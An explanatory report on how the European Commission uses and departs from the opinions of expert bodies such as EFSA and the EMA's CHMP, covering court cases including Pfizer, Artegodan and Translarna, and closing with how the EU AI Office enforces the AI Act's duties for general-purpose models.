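Food additives include colours, sweeteners and preservatives. EU law permits an additive only if it is safe at the proposed level, serves a technological need and does not mislead consumers. EFSA assesses safety and, if the data allow, sets an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. The Commission and the member states then decide which foods may contain the additive and how much.

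Titanium dioxide (E171) is a white pigment that manufacturers used in products such as chewing gum, sweets and icing. In 2016 EFSA found no sign of a health concern in the available data but asked for more studies. In May 2021, after reviewing new evidence, it concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe. The body absorbs little titanium dioxide, but the particles can accumulate, and EFSA could not rule out that they damage DNA. It therefore could not set an acceptable daily intake.

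The Commission followed EFSA's advice when it banned titanium dioxide from food in January 2022, giving manufacturers until August to stop using it. EFSA had not shown that the pigment harmed anyone who ate it, but the uncertainty was enough for a ban because an additive must be shown to be safe. British regulators reviewed EFSA's opinion and left the additive legal, so experts could reasonably disagree about the evidence.

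The Commission did not extend the ban to medicines, although the same scientific concern applied. Titanium dioxide colours and protects many tablets and capsules, and replacing it quickly could have caused shortages, which would do more harm than the loss of a food colouring. The Commission asked the EMA to review the matter.

A separate dispute concerned the classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled, which required suppliers to label them as such. The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022, and the annulment was upheld on appeal, according to Food Business MEA's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide carcinogen label citing need for stronger science*. The ruling did not lift the food ban, because the classification falls under chemicals law.

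### Why EFSA has no single departure rate

| Regime | Known count | Compared with EFSA's advice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims | At least eight refusals after favourable opinions | Stricter | The claims would encourage people to consume more sugar, fat or salt |
| Pesticides | No independent count; PAN Europe alleges hundreds of cases | More lenient, if these approvals count as departures | EFSA's concerns do not apply to every use, and national authorities can examine the rest |
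| Additives | No count; titanium dioxide was not a departure | The same | EFSA could not rule out damage to DNA |

Even for health claims, the rate of departure depends on which opinions are counted. According to EFSA's *Health claims*, by 2023 EFSA had evaluated more than 2,300 applications and the Commission had approved over 260 claims. The eight departures are about 0.3% of all the evaluations, but most evaluations were unfavourable and the Commission had little reason to depart from those. As a share of only the approved claims and the eight refusals, the departures are about 3%, or about 1.5% if the five glucose claims count as one. These figures exclude the caffeine claims.

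The 2012 list is also a poor basis for calculating how often decisions depart from EFSA's advice. Excluding botanical claims leaves about 2,560 of the 4,637 entries. If one in five of those received a favourable opinion, the total would be about 510, more than twice the 222 claims that the Commission permitted. But the Commission combined entries that described the same effect, so the difference is not the number of sound claims it refused. For example, one permitted claim, that drinks with carbohydrates and salts help the body absorb water during exercise, covers 17 entries.

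With pesticides, the Commission and PAN Europe disagree about what counts as a departure, so the number could be anywhere from none to hundreds.

A combined rate would also mostly reflect health claims, because EFSA has assessed so many of them, even though a misleading sentence on a packet of glucose tablets matters less than a pesticide that contaminates groundwater. It would count refusals that were stricter than EFSA's advice together with approvals that were more lenient, so a change in the rate would not show whether the Commission had become more cautious.

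## What must the Commission show in court when it departs from an expert opinion?

If the Commission disputes the science in an expert opinion, it must give specific reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. The EU's lower court set this test in 2002, in a case the EU institutions won. The courts also examine the experts' work when the Commission follows it, so the Commission can lose those cases too.

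### The ban on virginiamycin

For more than 30 years, farmers added small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed because treated animals reach slaughter weight sooner and eat less. Doctors did not use it, but it belongs to the streptogramins, a family that includes two human medicines, pristinamycin and Synercid. Bacteria that become resistant to one streptogramin may also resist the others. Specialists saw these drugs as a possible last resort against hospital infections that no longer responded to vancomycin, the main treatment.

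The EU feared that resistance would spread from bacteria in farm animals to bacteria in people. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), before the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), both sides accepted that nobody had proved this for streptogramins when the EU acted.

Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition (SCAN), whose work EFSA later took over, to examine the Danish evidence. In July, SCAN found no new evidence that resistance passed from animal to human bacteria. It concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where doctors did not use streptogramins. SCAN shared the general concern about resistance genes in farm animals, but thought a full assessment required data on how much resistance spread from livestock. It was confident that no harm would occur before that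 assessment could be completed.

Denmark then submitted a study on the transfer of a resistance gene between bacteria in the guts of live rats. SCAN replied in November that the study added nothing new. In December 1998, on a proposal from the Commission, the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued the Council.

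### The Pfizer test

The court held that an expert committee's job is to analyse the facts so that the institution can make an informed decision. The institution must ask the committee the right questions and then check whether the reasoning in the answer is complete, consistent and relevant.

If the institution rejects the committee's conclusions, it must give reasons whose scientific level is at least equal to the opinion's. It can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of at least equal weight. If it rejects only part of the opinion, it can also use the parts of the committee's reasoning that it accepts.

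The judges let the institutions disagree with expert opinions because the European Parliament holds the Commission to account, whereas scientists have no political responsibility, and scientific expertise alone does not justify the exercise of public power. But institutions that depart from an opinion to protect health must have no other aim. They must also examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning.

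The court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), mentions the careful and impartial examination but omits the most demanding part of the test, the requirement of an equal scientific level.

Trade associations supporting Pfizer argued that a committee's opinion binds the institutions. They cited an earlier case, summarised in Lexploria's *Case T-120/96* (1998), in which the Commission refused to list a veterinary substance despite a favourable opinion. The court replied that the rules in that case required the Commission to consult the committee before making a proposal.

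Medicines law also requires an opinion from the CHMP, but the opinion does not bind the Commission, which may depart from it under Article 10(1) of the 2004 regulation. Article 10(1) sets no standard for the Commission's reasons, so the Pfizer test supplies one. Because that standard is demanding, the Commission has a reason to return an opinion it doubts instead of departing from it.

The test applies only when the Commission disputes the science, which it did not do in the glucose case.

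### Why the ban survived

The Council met the test largely by using SCAN's own analysis. Danish researchers had found the same resistance gene in bacteria from animals and from hospital patients. SCAN thought a transfer between the two was less likely than other explanations, but did not rule it out. The institutions also cited the rat study and reports from bodies such as the World Health Organization, several of which recommended that farmers stop using growth promoters that could make bacteria resistant to human medicines.

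SCAN and the Council therefore disagreed less about the facts than about whether to wait for a full assessment. SCAN thought there was time for one, while the Council did not want to risk losing a last-resort treatment. The court treated the level of risk society should accept as a political decision.

The precautionary principle also reduced what the Council had to prove. It had to show that the risk assessment was as thorough as the circumstances allowed and gave it enough scientific evidence to conclude that there was a risk, but not that virginiamycin had harmed anyone. Speculation would not have been enough, and the Council could not demand zero risk. On complex scientific questions, the judges intervene only if an institution has made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion.

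At the hearing, the Council almost undermined its own case by arguing that nothing in SCAN's opinion could influence its position, because SCAN advised only the Commission. The court rejected this argument because the Council had obtained no other assessment and had adopted a proposal based mainly on SCAN's.

The court thus set a demanding test but applied it generously. Most scientific opinions acknowledge some uncertainty, which an institution can cite to be stricter than its experts. Approving a product against expert advice is much harder to justify under the test. If the CHMP finds that a company's trials do not show that a drug works, the doubts in its opinion count against the drug, and the Commission would need positive evidence of a benefit to authorise it.

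On the same day, the court upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although the institutions had not asked SCAN about it. The court found that they already knew enough about related antibiotics. The legal database Lexploria's summary of the judgment describes the power to withdraw an authorisation without an opinion as exceptional.

### Losing after following the experts

Two months later, the Commission lost a case in which it had followed its experts' recommendation. The Court of First Instance's *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002) concerned amphetamine-like appetite suppressants, which companies sold under national licences.

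In 1996 the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products, as the CHMP was then called, reviewed these drugs. Patients lost 2 to 5 kg on average in the short term, but regained the weight when they stopped taking them. The committee also linked the drugs to a rare and often fatal disease of the lung arteries. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks if only obese patients took the drugs, for no more than three months. The Commission told governments to amend the licences accordingly.

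In 1999 the committee recommended withdrawing the drugs. It now considered that an obesity treatment had to produce significant weight loss lasting at least a year, and nobody had shown that these drugs did. Four members dissented. They wanted to suspend the licences and have longer trials carried out. The Commission agreed with the majority and in March 2000 ordered governments to withdraw the licences.

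The committee had relied on essentially the same data as in 1996. It considered the only two new studies too poor to add anything. The Commission argued that the new evidence was a change in medical consensus, visible in recent treatment guidelines. It gave the example of streptomycin, which may still act against the tuberculosis bacterium but which doctors have abandoned for better drugs.

The court annulled the withdrawals because the Commission had no power to order them. The licences were national, and the 1996 consultation of the committee had been optional, so it had not transferred the governments' powers to the Commission.

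The judges added that the withdrawals would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had the power to order them. A company applying for a licence must prove that its drug works, but an authority withdrawing one must make the case against the drug. A stricter scientific standard could justify withdrawal only if new data or information supported the change. In a later judgment on damages, summarised on Lexploria, the General Court repeated that the committee had no new data and that the guidelines it cited did not show the supposed change in standard.

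The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2003) dismissed the appeal solely because the Commission had lacked the power to act. The Court did not rule on whether experts may change their assessment without new evidence. It therefore neither approved nor rejected, in that appeal, the best-known part of *Artegodan*, which is additional reasoning by the trial court.

The reasoning is open to dispute. It protects companies from losing a licence merely because the committee has new members or has become stricter. But doctors can learn to interpret old data better, and patients gain little from a drug that meets only an outdated standard. The reasoning would not have helped the maker of Translarna, because new studies had failed to confirm that its drug worked.

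### How courts review the experts

Companies cannot normally sue over an expert opinion alone, because the opinion is not itself a decision. They can challenge it once the Commission has acted on it. If the Commission follows an opinion, the opinion becomes part of the decision and the court reviews both, as the EU General Court explained in *GMPO v Commission* (2019).

How closely the judges review a finding depends on the kind of question it answers. In the GMPO case, an EMA committee had to decide whether a new drug for Wilson's disease, a rare disorder, would significantly benefit patients. The new drug was no more effective than an existing one licensed in only one country, so the company argued that its product would be easier to obtain. The committee found that at least 26 member states had ways to import the existing drug. Because this was mainly a question of fact, the court reviewed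 the finding in full rather than only for manifest errors.

A company disputing a scientific question may have a better chance if it challenges the experts' impartiality. PharmaMar did so after the Commission refused to authorise its cancer drug Aplidin in 2018. The General Court annulled the refusal in 2020, finding that the procedure had not sufficiently guaranteed impartiality. Germany and Estonia appealed, although the Commission had decided not to, according to European Biotechnology Magazine's *EMA-Gate*.

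The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's ruling in June 2023. The General Court had wrongly treated experts from a university hospital as employees of a pharmaceutical company, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Germany and Estonia v Pharma Mar and Commission* (2023). The EMA's rules exclude company employees, but the agency needs hospital specialists, who treat patients and run trials. The case returned to the General Court, and in 2024 the Commission revoked the refusal before the dispute ended.

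D & A Pharma sought authorisation for Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The company asked the EMA to consult its standing psychiatry group, but the agency convened an ad hoc group instead. The Commission refused authorisation in July 2020, and the General Court dismissed the company's case in 2022. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal.

An overlap between an expert's roles is enough to compromise the EMA's impartiality, whatever the expert's personal conduct, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check* (2024). A company therefore does not have to prove that an expert was biased. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis notes in *Court of Justice of European Union Clarifies Impartiality Requirements for Experts Consulted* (2024) that the EMA had also broken its own procedural guidelines.

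The two judgments are compatible because *Pharma Mar* concerns an expert's employer and *D & A Pharma* concerns the expert's own work on competing products. A cancer specialist at a university hospital can advise the EMA on a new drug unless they are also advising the maker of a competing one.

The Hopveus judgment immediately affected the EMA's assessment of the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi. The agency's neurology group had discussed the drug on 11 March 2024, three days before the ruling. By 22 March the agency had annulled the group's advice, which delayed the assessment, according to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024).

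According to a legal commentary on Lexis+, the difficulty is likely to be greatest with rare diseases, because few experts are qualified and most of them also work for the industry. A strict rule on conflicts of interest could leave the EMA with impartial advisers who know less about the disease. The agency could reduce this problem by questioning conflicted specialists without letting them help draw the group's conclusions.

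A company that wins a court challenge over the experts' impartiality gets a new assessment, not an authorisation. The new experts may reach the same conclusion, and the medicine stays off the market in the meantime.

### Who can sue

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company challenge a decision addressed to it, such as a refusal to authorise its medicine. Member states, the European Parliament and the Council can also sue without showing that a decision affects them personally. Anyone else challenging a decision on a particular product must show that it concerns them directly and individually. Individual concern means that the decision affects them because of something that distinguishes them from everybody else.

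Because the virginiamycin ban was a general regulation, Pfizer had to meet the strict requirement of showing that the ban concerned it individually. The court held that being the world's only producer was not enough, but it heard the case because the ban had interrupted a reassessment in which Pfizer had applied for a new authorisation.

In *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* (2026), the law firm Altius sorts earlier cases on medicines by who brought them. The table draws on Altius's examples and adds two groups.

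| Who sues | Access to the EU courts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company that applied | Yes | PharmaMar, over Aplidin |
| A competitor | Often, if the decision affects its own rights | Biogen, over generic versions of its drug Tecfidera |
| A member state | Yes | Sweden, over the weedkiller paraquat |
| An environmental organisation | After asking the Commission to review its decision | GM crops and pesticides |
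| A private individual | Hardly ever | Failed challenges to COVID-19 vaccines |
| A patients' association | Hardly ever | Failed challenge over Translarna |

The Translarna case was the first in which the General Court considered whether a patients' association could challenge a Commission refusal to renew a drug's authorisation. Mothers of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy founded the association in Parma on 29 March 2025, one day after the Commission refused to renew Translarna's authorisation, and the association sued a month later.

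On 12 January 2026, the court dismissed the case without considering whether the refusal was justified. Cuatrecasas' *The GCEU denies standing to a patients' association* (2026) sets out the three situations in which an association can sue:

- The law gives it specific procedural rights. This association had none, and it did not exist when the Commission made its decision.
- Its members could sue individually. These mothers could not, because the decision affected them in the same way as other parents of children with the disease.
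- The decision harms its own position, for example as a negotiator. Only the company and the Commission had taken part in the procedure.

Founding the association earlier would probably not have been enough. Its members would still have been in the same position as other parents, and it would still have needed a formal role in the procedure.

Patients' associations can sometimes be heard by joining a case that a company has brought, as one did when Advanz Pharma sued the Commission. But if the company accepts a refusal for commercial reasons, the patients cannot continue without it.

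### Is a refusal riskier than an approval?

An unjustified refusal to authorise a medicine is more likely to end up in court than an unjustified approval. The company has standing to challenge a refusal and a strong financial reason to do so. It has no reason to challenge an approval, and the patients put at risk usually cannot do so directly. If they are harmed, they may be able to sue the manufacturer in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the authorisation was valid, but this route is slow and uncertain.

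Competitors can sometimes challenge an approval, but usually to protect their market. CTRS, the maker of Orphacol, challenged the authorisation of a rival product to defend its exclusive right to sell a drug for the same disorders. A competitor has less reason to sue over a dangerous drug if no product of its own is at stake.

Governments are the most plausible challengers of an unsafe approval. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU approval of the weedkiller paraquat in a case brought by Sweden. The Commission had approved it without properly examining studies that linked paraquat to Parkinson's disease. A government that loses a vote on a medicine could bring a similar case.

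A refusal is more likely to lead to a lawsuit, but it can be easier to defend. The Commission can cite scientific uncertainty, as the Council did over virginiamycin, and the judges will not replace its assessment with their own. But the Commission lost the Orphacol case, mainly because it had misread the legal requirements for evidence, and judges do not defer to it on that question.

Even when the Commission loses in court, it may not have to pay damages. Artegodan, one of the companies that sold the appetite suppressants, sought compensation after the court annulled the withdrawals but did not get it. Salvatore (2017), in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market*, explains that an unlawful withdrawal entitles a company to damages only if the breach is sufficiently serious.

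Compensation for delay is also hard to obtain. The Court of First Instance held the EU liable because the Commission was slow to propose residue limits for the hormone progesterone after a favourable expert opinion. According to a summary on Lexploria, the Court of Justice faulted this reasoning in 2005 because the lower court had not explained why the Commission had to follow that opinion when other sources contradicted it.

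A ban or refusal also normally stays in force during the case. In 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the virginiamycin ban because the possible harm to public health outweighed Pfizer's losses, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Pfizer then waited until 2002 for a judgment. The maker of Hopveus waited almost four years for the Court of Justice to annul the refusal to authorise the medicine.

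The Commission is not known to have authorised a medicine against the CHMP's final opinion, even though few people could challenge such an approval in court. If fear of lawsuits determined its decisions, it would sometimes approve such medicines. Its duty to explain why it departs from an opinion and its need for governments' support probably discourage these approvals more than the courts do.

The imbalance is smaller for GM crops and pesticides. Under Regulation 1367/2006, an environmental organisation that has existed for more than two years can ask the Commission to review a decision it believes breaks environmental law, and can challenge the reply in court. Until 2021 this right did not cover measures of general application, such as approvals of pesticide substances. When PAN Europe complained to the European Ombudsman in 2018, it therefore had little prospect of challenging those approvals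 in the EU courts.

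## If decisions nearly always follow the experts, who is really deciding?

For most medicines, the CHMP effectively decides, but it writes its opinions knowing that the Commission, a government or a company may challenge them. EFSA has less power over GM crops. The Commission follows EFSA's opinions on imports, but a favourable opinion has not been enough to get a crop grown in Europe.

A low departure rate cannot show on its own who is really deciding. The Commission would rarely depart from an opinion if it adopted whatever the experts recommended, but also if the experts recommended only what it would accept. The main explanations differ in what else they predict, and more than one may be true.

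| Why departures are rare | What else should happen if this is right |
|---|---|
| The Commission merely ratifies opinions | It adopts weak opinions as readily as strong ones and seldom asks questions |
| The experts write opinions that can survive a challenge | They take most care over disputed cases, and the Commission steps in when somebody complains |
| Companies withdraw weak applications | Many applications end before an opinion, and few opinions are negative |
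| The Commission shapes the answer beforehand | Its influence appears in the law, the guidelines and the questions it asks |

### Ratification or the threat of a challenge

*Driven by Expertise and Insulation?* (Ossege, 2015) draws on 39 interviews with people in and around the EMA, EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), including Commission officials and representatives of industry federations and campaign groups. All but one thought that the agencies reached their scientific conclusions largely free of outside influence. The Commission sends observers to the expert committees, but they seldom join the discussion. One interviewee who took part in an ECHA committee could not recall the observers saying anything, and another, at the EMA, said the Commission lacked the scientific grounding to do more than ask questions.

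This supports the view that the Commission ratifies routine opinions. But it does more than ratify, as it has sent back opinions on all five of the contested medicines since 2010. Ossege also found that officials monitor some assessments closely to learn of conflicting scientific arguments before they have to defend the decision in court.

Gehring and Krapohl explain this pattern by comparing two kinds of oversight, a police patrol and a fire alarm. The Commission and the governments have the power to patrol, since they can examine every opinion, but in practice they wait for an alarm. It might come from a company whose drug the CHMP has rejected or from an outvoted committee member. The experts therefore try to write opinions that nobody can convincingly challenge. On this account, the Commission's power to refuse affects opinions even if the Commission never uses it.

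A record of zero departures from expert opinions doesn't show whether the threat of being overruled influences the experts. Evidence that they behave differently when a dispute is likely is more useful. An EMA interviewee told Ossege that staff take extra care over the wording of conclusions in sensitive files and follow the procedure strictly. An EFSA interviewee described similar care in writing opinions but denied that criticism changed the evaluation itself. That denial is weak evidence, because an EFSA interviewee would be expected to make it.

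ECHA's assessment of gallium arsenide, a compound used in microelectronics, shows what manufacturers can achieve by raising an alarm. ECHA's experts classified it as highly carcinogenic, and manufacturers complained that when they commented on the proposal, they had not known the result could be so strict. The Commission, wary of litigation, asked for a new evaluation, and the experts moved the compound down one category. A member of the expert committee conceded that this "sounds like a rotten compromise" but maintained that the committee had worked independently. The lower category placed similar burdens on industry, so the manufacturers mainly gained time.

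Most of the contested medicines fit the fire-alarm account too. The makers of Glybera, Translarna and Aplidin had all disputed negative opinions, and the CHMP was divided over Leqembi. Orphacol is an exception because the Commission raised the objection itself.

Lawsuits are also a real threat. The EMA took part in 12 cases before the EU courts in 2025, according to its *Annual activity report 2025* (2026).

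Gehring and Krapohl also treat the CHMP's frequent consensus as evidence that its members argue about science. If members were bargaining for their countries, they reason, majorities would outvote minorities more often. The committee still reached 92% of its opinions by consensus in 2024, according to OncoDaily's *From Ambition to Execution*, about the same share as in its first years. But members may also reach consensus by deferring to the two rapporteurs, since few members can check a whole application themselves.

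### Applications that never reach an opinion

Companies can withdraw an application before the CHMP gives its opinion, and they do so more often than they receive a negative opinion, according to the EMA's *Annual Report 2023*, *Key figures in 2024* and *Key figures in 2025*.

| Year | Positive opinions | Negative opinions | Withdrawn before an opinion | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 3 | 18 | 18% |
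| 2024 | 114 | 5 | 8 | 6% |
| 2025 | 104 | 7 | 20 | 15% |

Over the three years, 61 applications failed at this stage. Companies withdrew 46 of them, about three quarters. Withdrawals also outnumbered negative opinions among applications submitted between 2009 and 2011. Ossege calculated that companies withdrew about 14.5% of these, while 5.5% received a negative opinion.

Companies usually withdraw applications because the data are not good enough. The EMA interviewee quoted by Ossege said the agency asks for more information "either to solve the problem in a positive way" or to let the company know that it had better withdraw. Many withdrawals are therefore, in effect, rejections by the experts. From 2023 to 2025, small and medium-sized companies withdrew eight of their 34 applications (24%), compared with 13% for all companies.

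The experts' influence begins even earlier, because companies can ask the EMA how to design their trials. Companies had received such advice for 60% of the medicines the CHMP recommended in 2024, and for 79% of those with a new active substance. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* cites an EMA analysis in which 15% of companies that followed the advice failed to get approval, compared with 25% of all applicants. Companies that follow the advice may also be better organised, which could explain part of the difference.

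The European Ombudsman warned that people who approve a trial's design while advising a company may be reluctant to find fault with it later. In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs had earlier led the work on advice about the same medicine. The Ombudsman suggested that at least one rapporteur be someone who had no such role.

Withdrawals and early advice explain why negative opinions are rare, but they do little to explain why the Commission accepts the positive ones, of which there were 295 in these three years. If all 46 withdrawn applications had received negative opinions, and the Commission had overruled one in ten of the resulting 61, there would have been only about six more departures from the experts' opinions in 356 cases, or 1.7%. Even that is a high estimate, because the Commission is not known to have authorised any medicine against the CHMP's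 final opinion. Withdrawals therefore mostly conceal disagreement between companies and experts.

### Influence before the opinion

The Commission can influence an opinion without interfering in the assessment, because it proposes the laws that define what the experts must examine. Ossege gives an extreme example from health claims. EFSA rejected the claim that water prevents dehydration because of the wording of the regulation, which required the applicant to name a risk factor for a disease. The applicant had named water loss in tissues, which EFSA regarded as a measure of dehydration itself.

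For medicines, the law sets the same question for every application, so the Commission cannot reword it to suit a particular drug unless it sends the opinion back, as it did with Glybera. Guidelines specify details such as what evidence a trial must provide. The Commission and the EMA publish them, but the CHMP's working groups draft many of them. Gehring and Krapohl see the guidelines mainly as a way for the experts to bind themselves. The guidelines are not legally binding, but a company could cite them in court to challenge an opinion that ignored them.

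The Commission has more freedom to choose how it words its questions to EFSA. According to Weimer and Pisani, it asked whether there was "any scientific reason to believe" that maize 1507 was likely to cause harm. A lack of evidence leads to a favourable answer to that question, but it might have led to an unfavourable one if the Commission had asked whether the company had shown the maize to be harmless to butterflies.

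The Commission's later questions also affected EFSA's language. In 2005 EFSA wrote that growing the maize "will not have adverse effects", but after the Commission asked for more detail, it called such effects "unlikely". There is no evidence that the Commission worded its original question to get a favourable answer, and Weimer and Pisani describe the wording only as broad. Still, the interviews about agencies' independence would not reveal this kind of influence, because scientists can answer a question without interference even when they had no say in what it was.

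### Why governments accept opinions on medicines but not on GM crops

The Commission's draft decisions usually follow the experts' advice on both medicines and GM crops. Governments support almost all the medicine drafts but deadlock over the GM crop drafts, possibly in part because of who the experts are.

CHMP members mostly come from national regulators. A draft opinion therefore has to satisfy people from many regulatory traditions before it reaches the Commission, and by the time governments vote, their own experts have already taken part. EFSA's panels consist of independent scientists. When EFSA renewed the panels in 2015, it stressed that many members came from universities and research institutes, according to *Recruitment errors* (2017), a critical report on the agency by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The legal scholar Vesco Paskalev, in *Commission's GM Review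 and Reform Proposal* (2015), calls EFSA "perhaps the most supranational of all agencies". National authorities sit only on an advisory body, so a government can reject an EFSA opinion without contradicting any of its own officials.

Gehring and Krapohl conclude that a CHMP more independent of governments would have less influence over decisions. The EMA would need a much larger scientific staff to replace the help of national regulators, and Gehring and Krapohl expect that the Commission and the governments would respond to such a concentration of expertise by checking the agency's opinions more closely.

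The argument is plausible for medicines, but it does not explain the deadlocks on GM crops well:

- EFSA's other panels also consist of independent scientists, but votes on the products they assess rarely end in deadlock.
- National regulators draft the assessments of pesticides, but governments still deadlocked over glyphosate.
- A national regulator also assesses GM crops intended for cultivation, and these meet more opposition than imports.
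- The CHMP's forerunner already brought together national officials in the 1970s and 1980s, but governments often ignored its opinions.

Public opposition explains the food cases better. Many voters dislike GM crops and glyphosate, but few have views on a new food enzyme. Patients also want new medicines, while hardly any shoppers ask for GM food. The old medicines committee failed for a different reason, because each government still had its own licence to defend.

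The narrower legal test for medicines explains the votes less well, because governments do not have to justify an abstention. It matters more for the Commission, which has more freedom to refuse foods on grounds beyond the scientific opinion. But the Commission has refused health claims and not GM imports that EFSA considered safe, which suggests that this freedom is not decisive. National regulators' role in the CHMP probably makes governments more willing to trust its routine opinions, but governments still deadlocked twice over Leqembi, on which the experts themselves had disagreed.

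### Can science and policy be separated?

Critics argue that experts make policy choices and present them as science. This is hard to avoid with medicines. The CHMP had to judge how much bleeding in the brain was acceptable in return for Leqembi's small benefit, and no trial could settle that question. Even Gehring and Krapohl, who largely defend the system, accept that there are often several reasonable ways to weigh benefits against side effects.

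EFSA's findings about safety also require judgment, although they look more purely scientific. Paskalev points out that EFSA concludes that antibiotic resistance is likely or unlikely to spread from a GM plant to bacteria, without calculating the probability. Somebody then has to decide how unlikely is safe enough. Experts can also change their minds without new data. In one of Paskalev's examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency reversed its conclusion about a weedkiller after six years on the basis of the same mouse study.

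Marjolein van Asselt and Ellen Vos, whose work Paskalev cites, call a related problem the "uncertainty paradox". Experts readily admit that they cannot know all the effects of a new technology, but authorities still turn to them for certainty. Assessors then tend to treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm.

Erik Millstone, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, argues that the problem begins before the assessment, when somebody must choose which harms count, which studies to include and how much proof to require. He wants policymakers to make these choices openly instead of leaving them to the experts.

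The split can also let each body pass responsibility to the other. In the case of maize 1507, EFSA treated the company's monitoring plan as outside its remit, and Weimer and Pisani object that the Commission left most of EFSA's doubts out of its proposal. Neither body explained why the remaining uncertainty was acceptable.

Paskalev goes further and argues that EFSA has become the real decision-maker on GM crops. Under the Pfizer test, the Commission needs evidence of at least equal weight to dispute an EFSA opinion. But EFSA's task is to gather all the relevant evidence, so there may be none left for the Commission to use. If the Commission must therefore always agree, it has handed its discretion to EFSA, which the Meroni doctrine forbids.

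Paskalev thinks the law does leave the Commission a choice, because the courts give it broad discretion and it can rely on other legitimate factors, such as farming practices or environmental goals. The complaint is that the Commission behaves as if it had no choice. The courts have since confirmed part of this reading in the glucose case, which the Commission won by relying on such factors. But the claim that EFSA decides is too strong for cultivation. EFSA never withdrew its favourable conclusion on maize 1507, and farmers are still not allowed to grow it. Ossege describes EFSA more accurately as an agency that writes its opinions freely but has limited influence on policy. Its freedom and its limited influence may be connected, since lobbyists have less reason to pressure experts whose opinions do not settle the matter.

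Those who want to protect experts from politics also have a good argument. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (2000) warned that the Commission was becoming more political and more dependent on Parliament, which made its long-term commitments less credible. A commissioner who needs votes this year has a reason to relax a standard that protects patients for decades. However, Majone proposed giving independent agencies far more power, which is not quite a defence of the present split.

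Gehring and Krapohl defend the arrangement for medicines as it stands. In their view, the legal criteria restrain politicians more than scientists, as long as the scientists produce convincing opinions. A company can influence the result only with data and arguments that bear on those criteria. They cite a 2001 survey for the Commission in which more than 90% of applicant companies and all 15 national regulators were satisfied with the procedure. Doctors and patients were only slightly less positive. But companies' satisfaction is weak evidence that the system protects patients, and other scholars have accused it of favouring industry.

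Leaving the final decision to the Commission also means that Parliament can hold somebody to account, which the judges in *Pfizer* considered essential. This safeguard is weaker when the Commission tells Parliament that it had no choice.

The critics are right that opinions contain value judgments. Giving the assessment back to the Commission would not remove them, and it would restore the conflict of interest that the BSE scandal exposed. It would be better for the experts to state these judgments openly. If the CHMP said how large a benefit would have justified Leqembi's risks, the Commission could disagree with that threshold without disputing the trial results.

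## How does the EU AI Office obtain expert testing, and who acts on it?

The AI Office gets most of its evidence about AI models from the companies that make them, which run their own tests or hire outside evaluators. It can also test a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, or receive a formal warning from a panel of 60 scientists. The Commission decides what to do with this evidence, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. By early December 2026, the Office had sent developers formal questions, but the Commission had not announced any evaluation of its own or any warning from the panel.

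### No permission before release

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike the maker of a new medicine, the developer of such a model does not need the Commission's permission to release it. Developers must still meet duties such as keeping technical documentation, and the Commission can take action against those that do not.

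Only the Commission can enforce these duties. Article 88, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Under the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 90*, any reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission, so the Office is not a separate authority.

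Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute explains. Stan (2026) reported the Commission's new powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

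### Models with systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, those whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 55, their developers must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ is roughly 10²⁵.

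The amount of computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because a small model trained with newer methods can outperform a larger, older one. Under Article 52, the Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

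### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work at universities. According to the Commission, they include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and their chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland.

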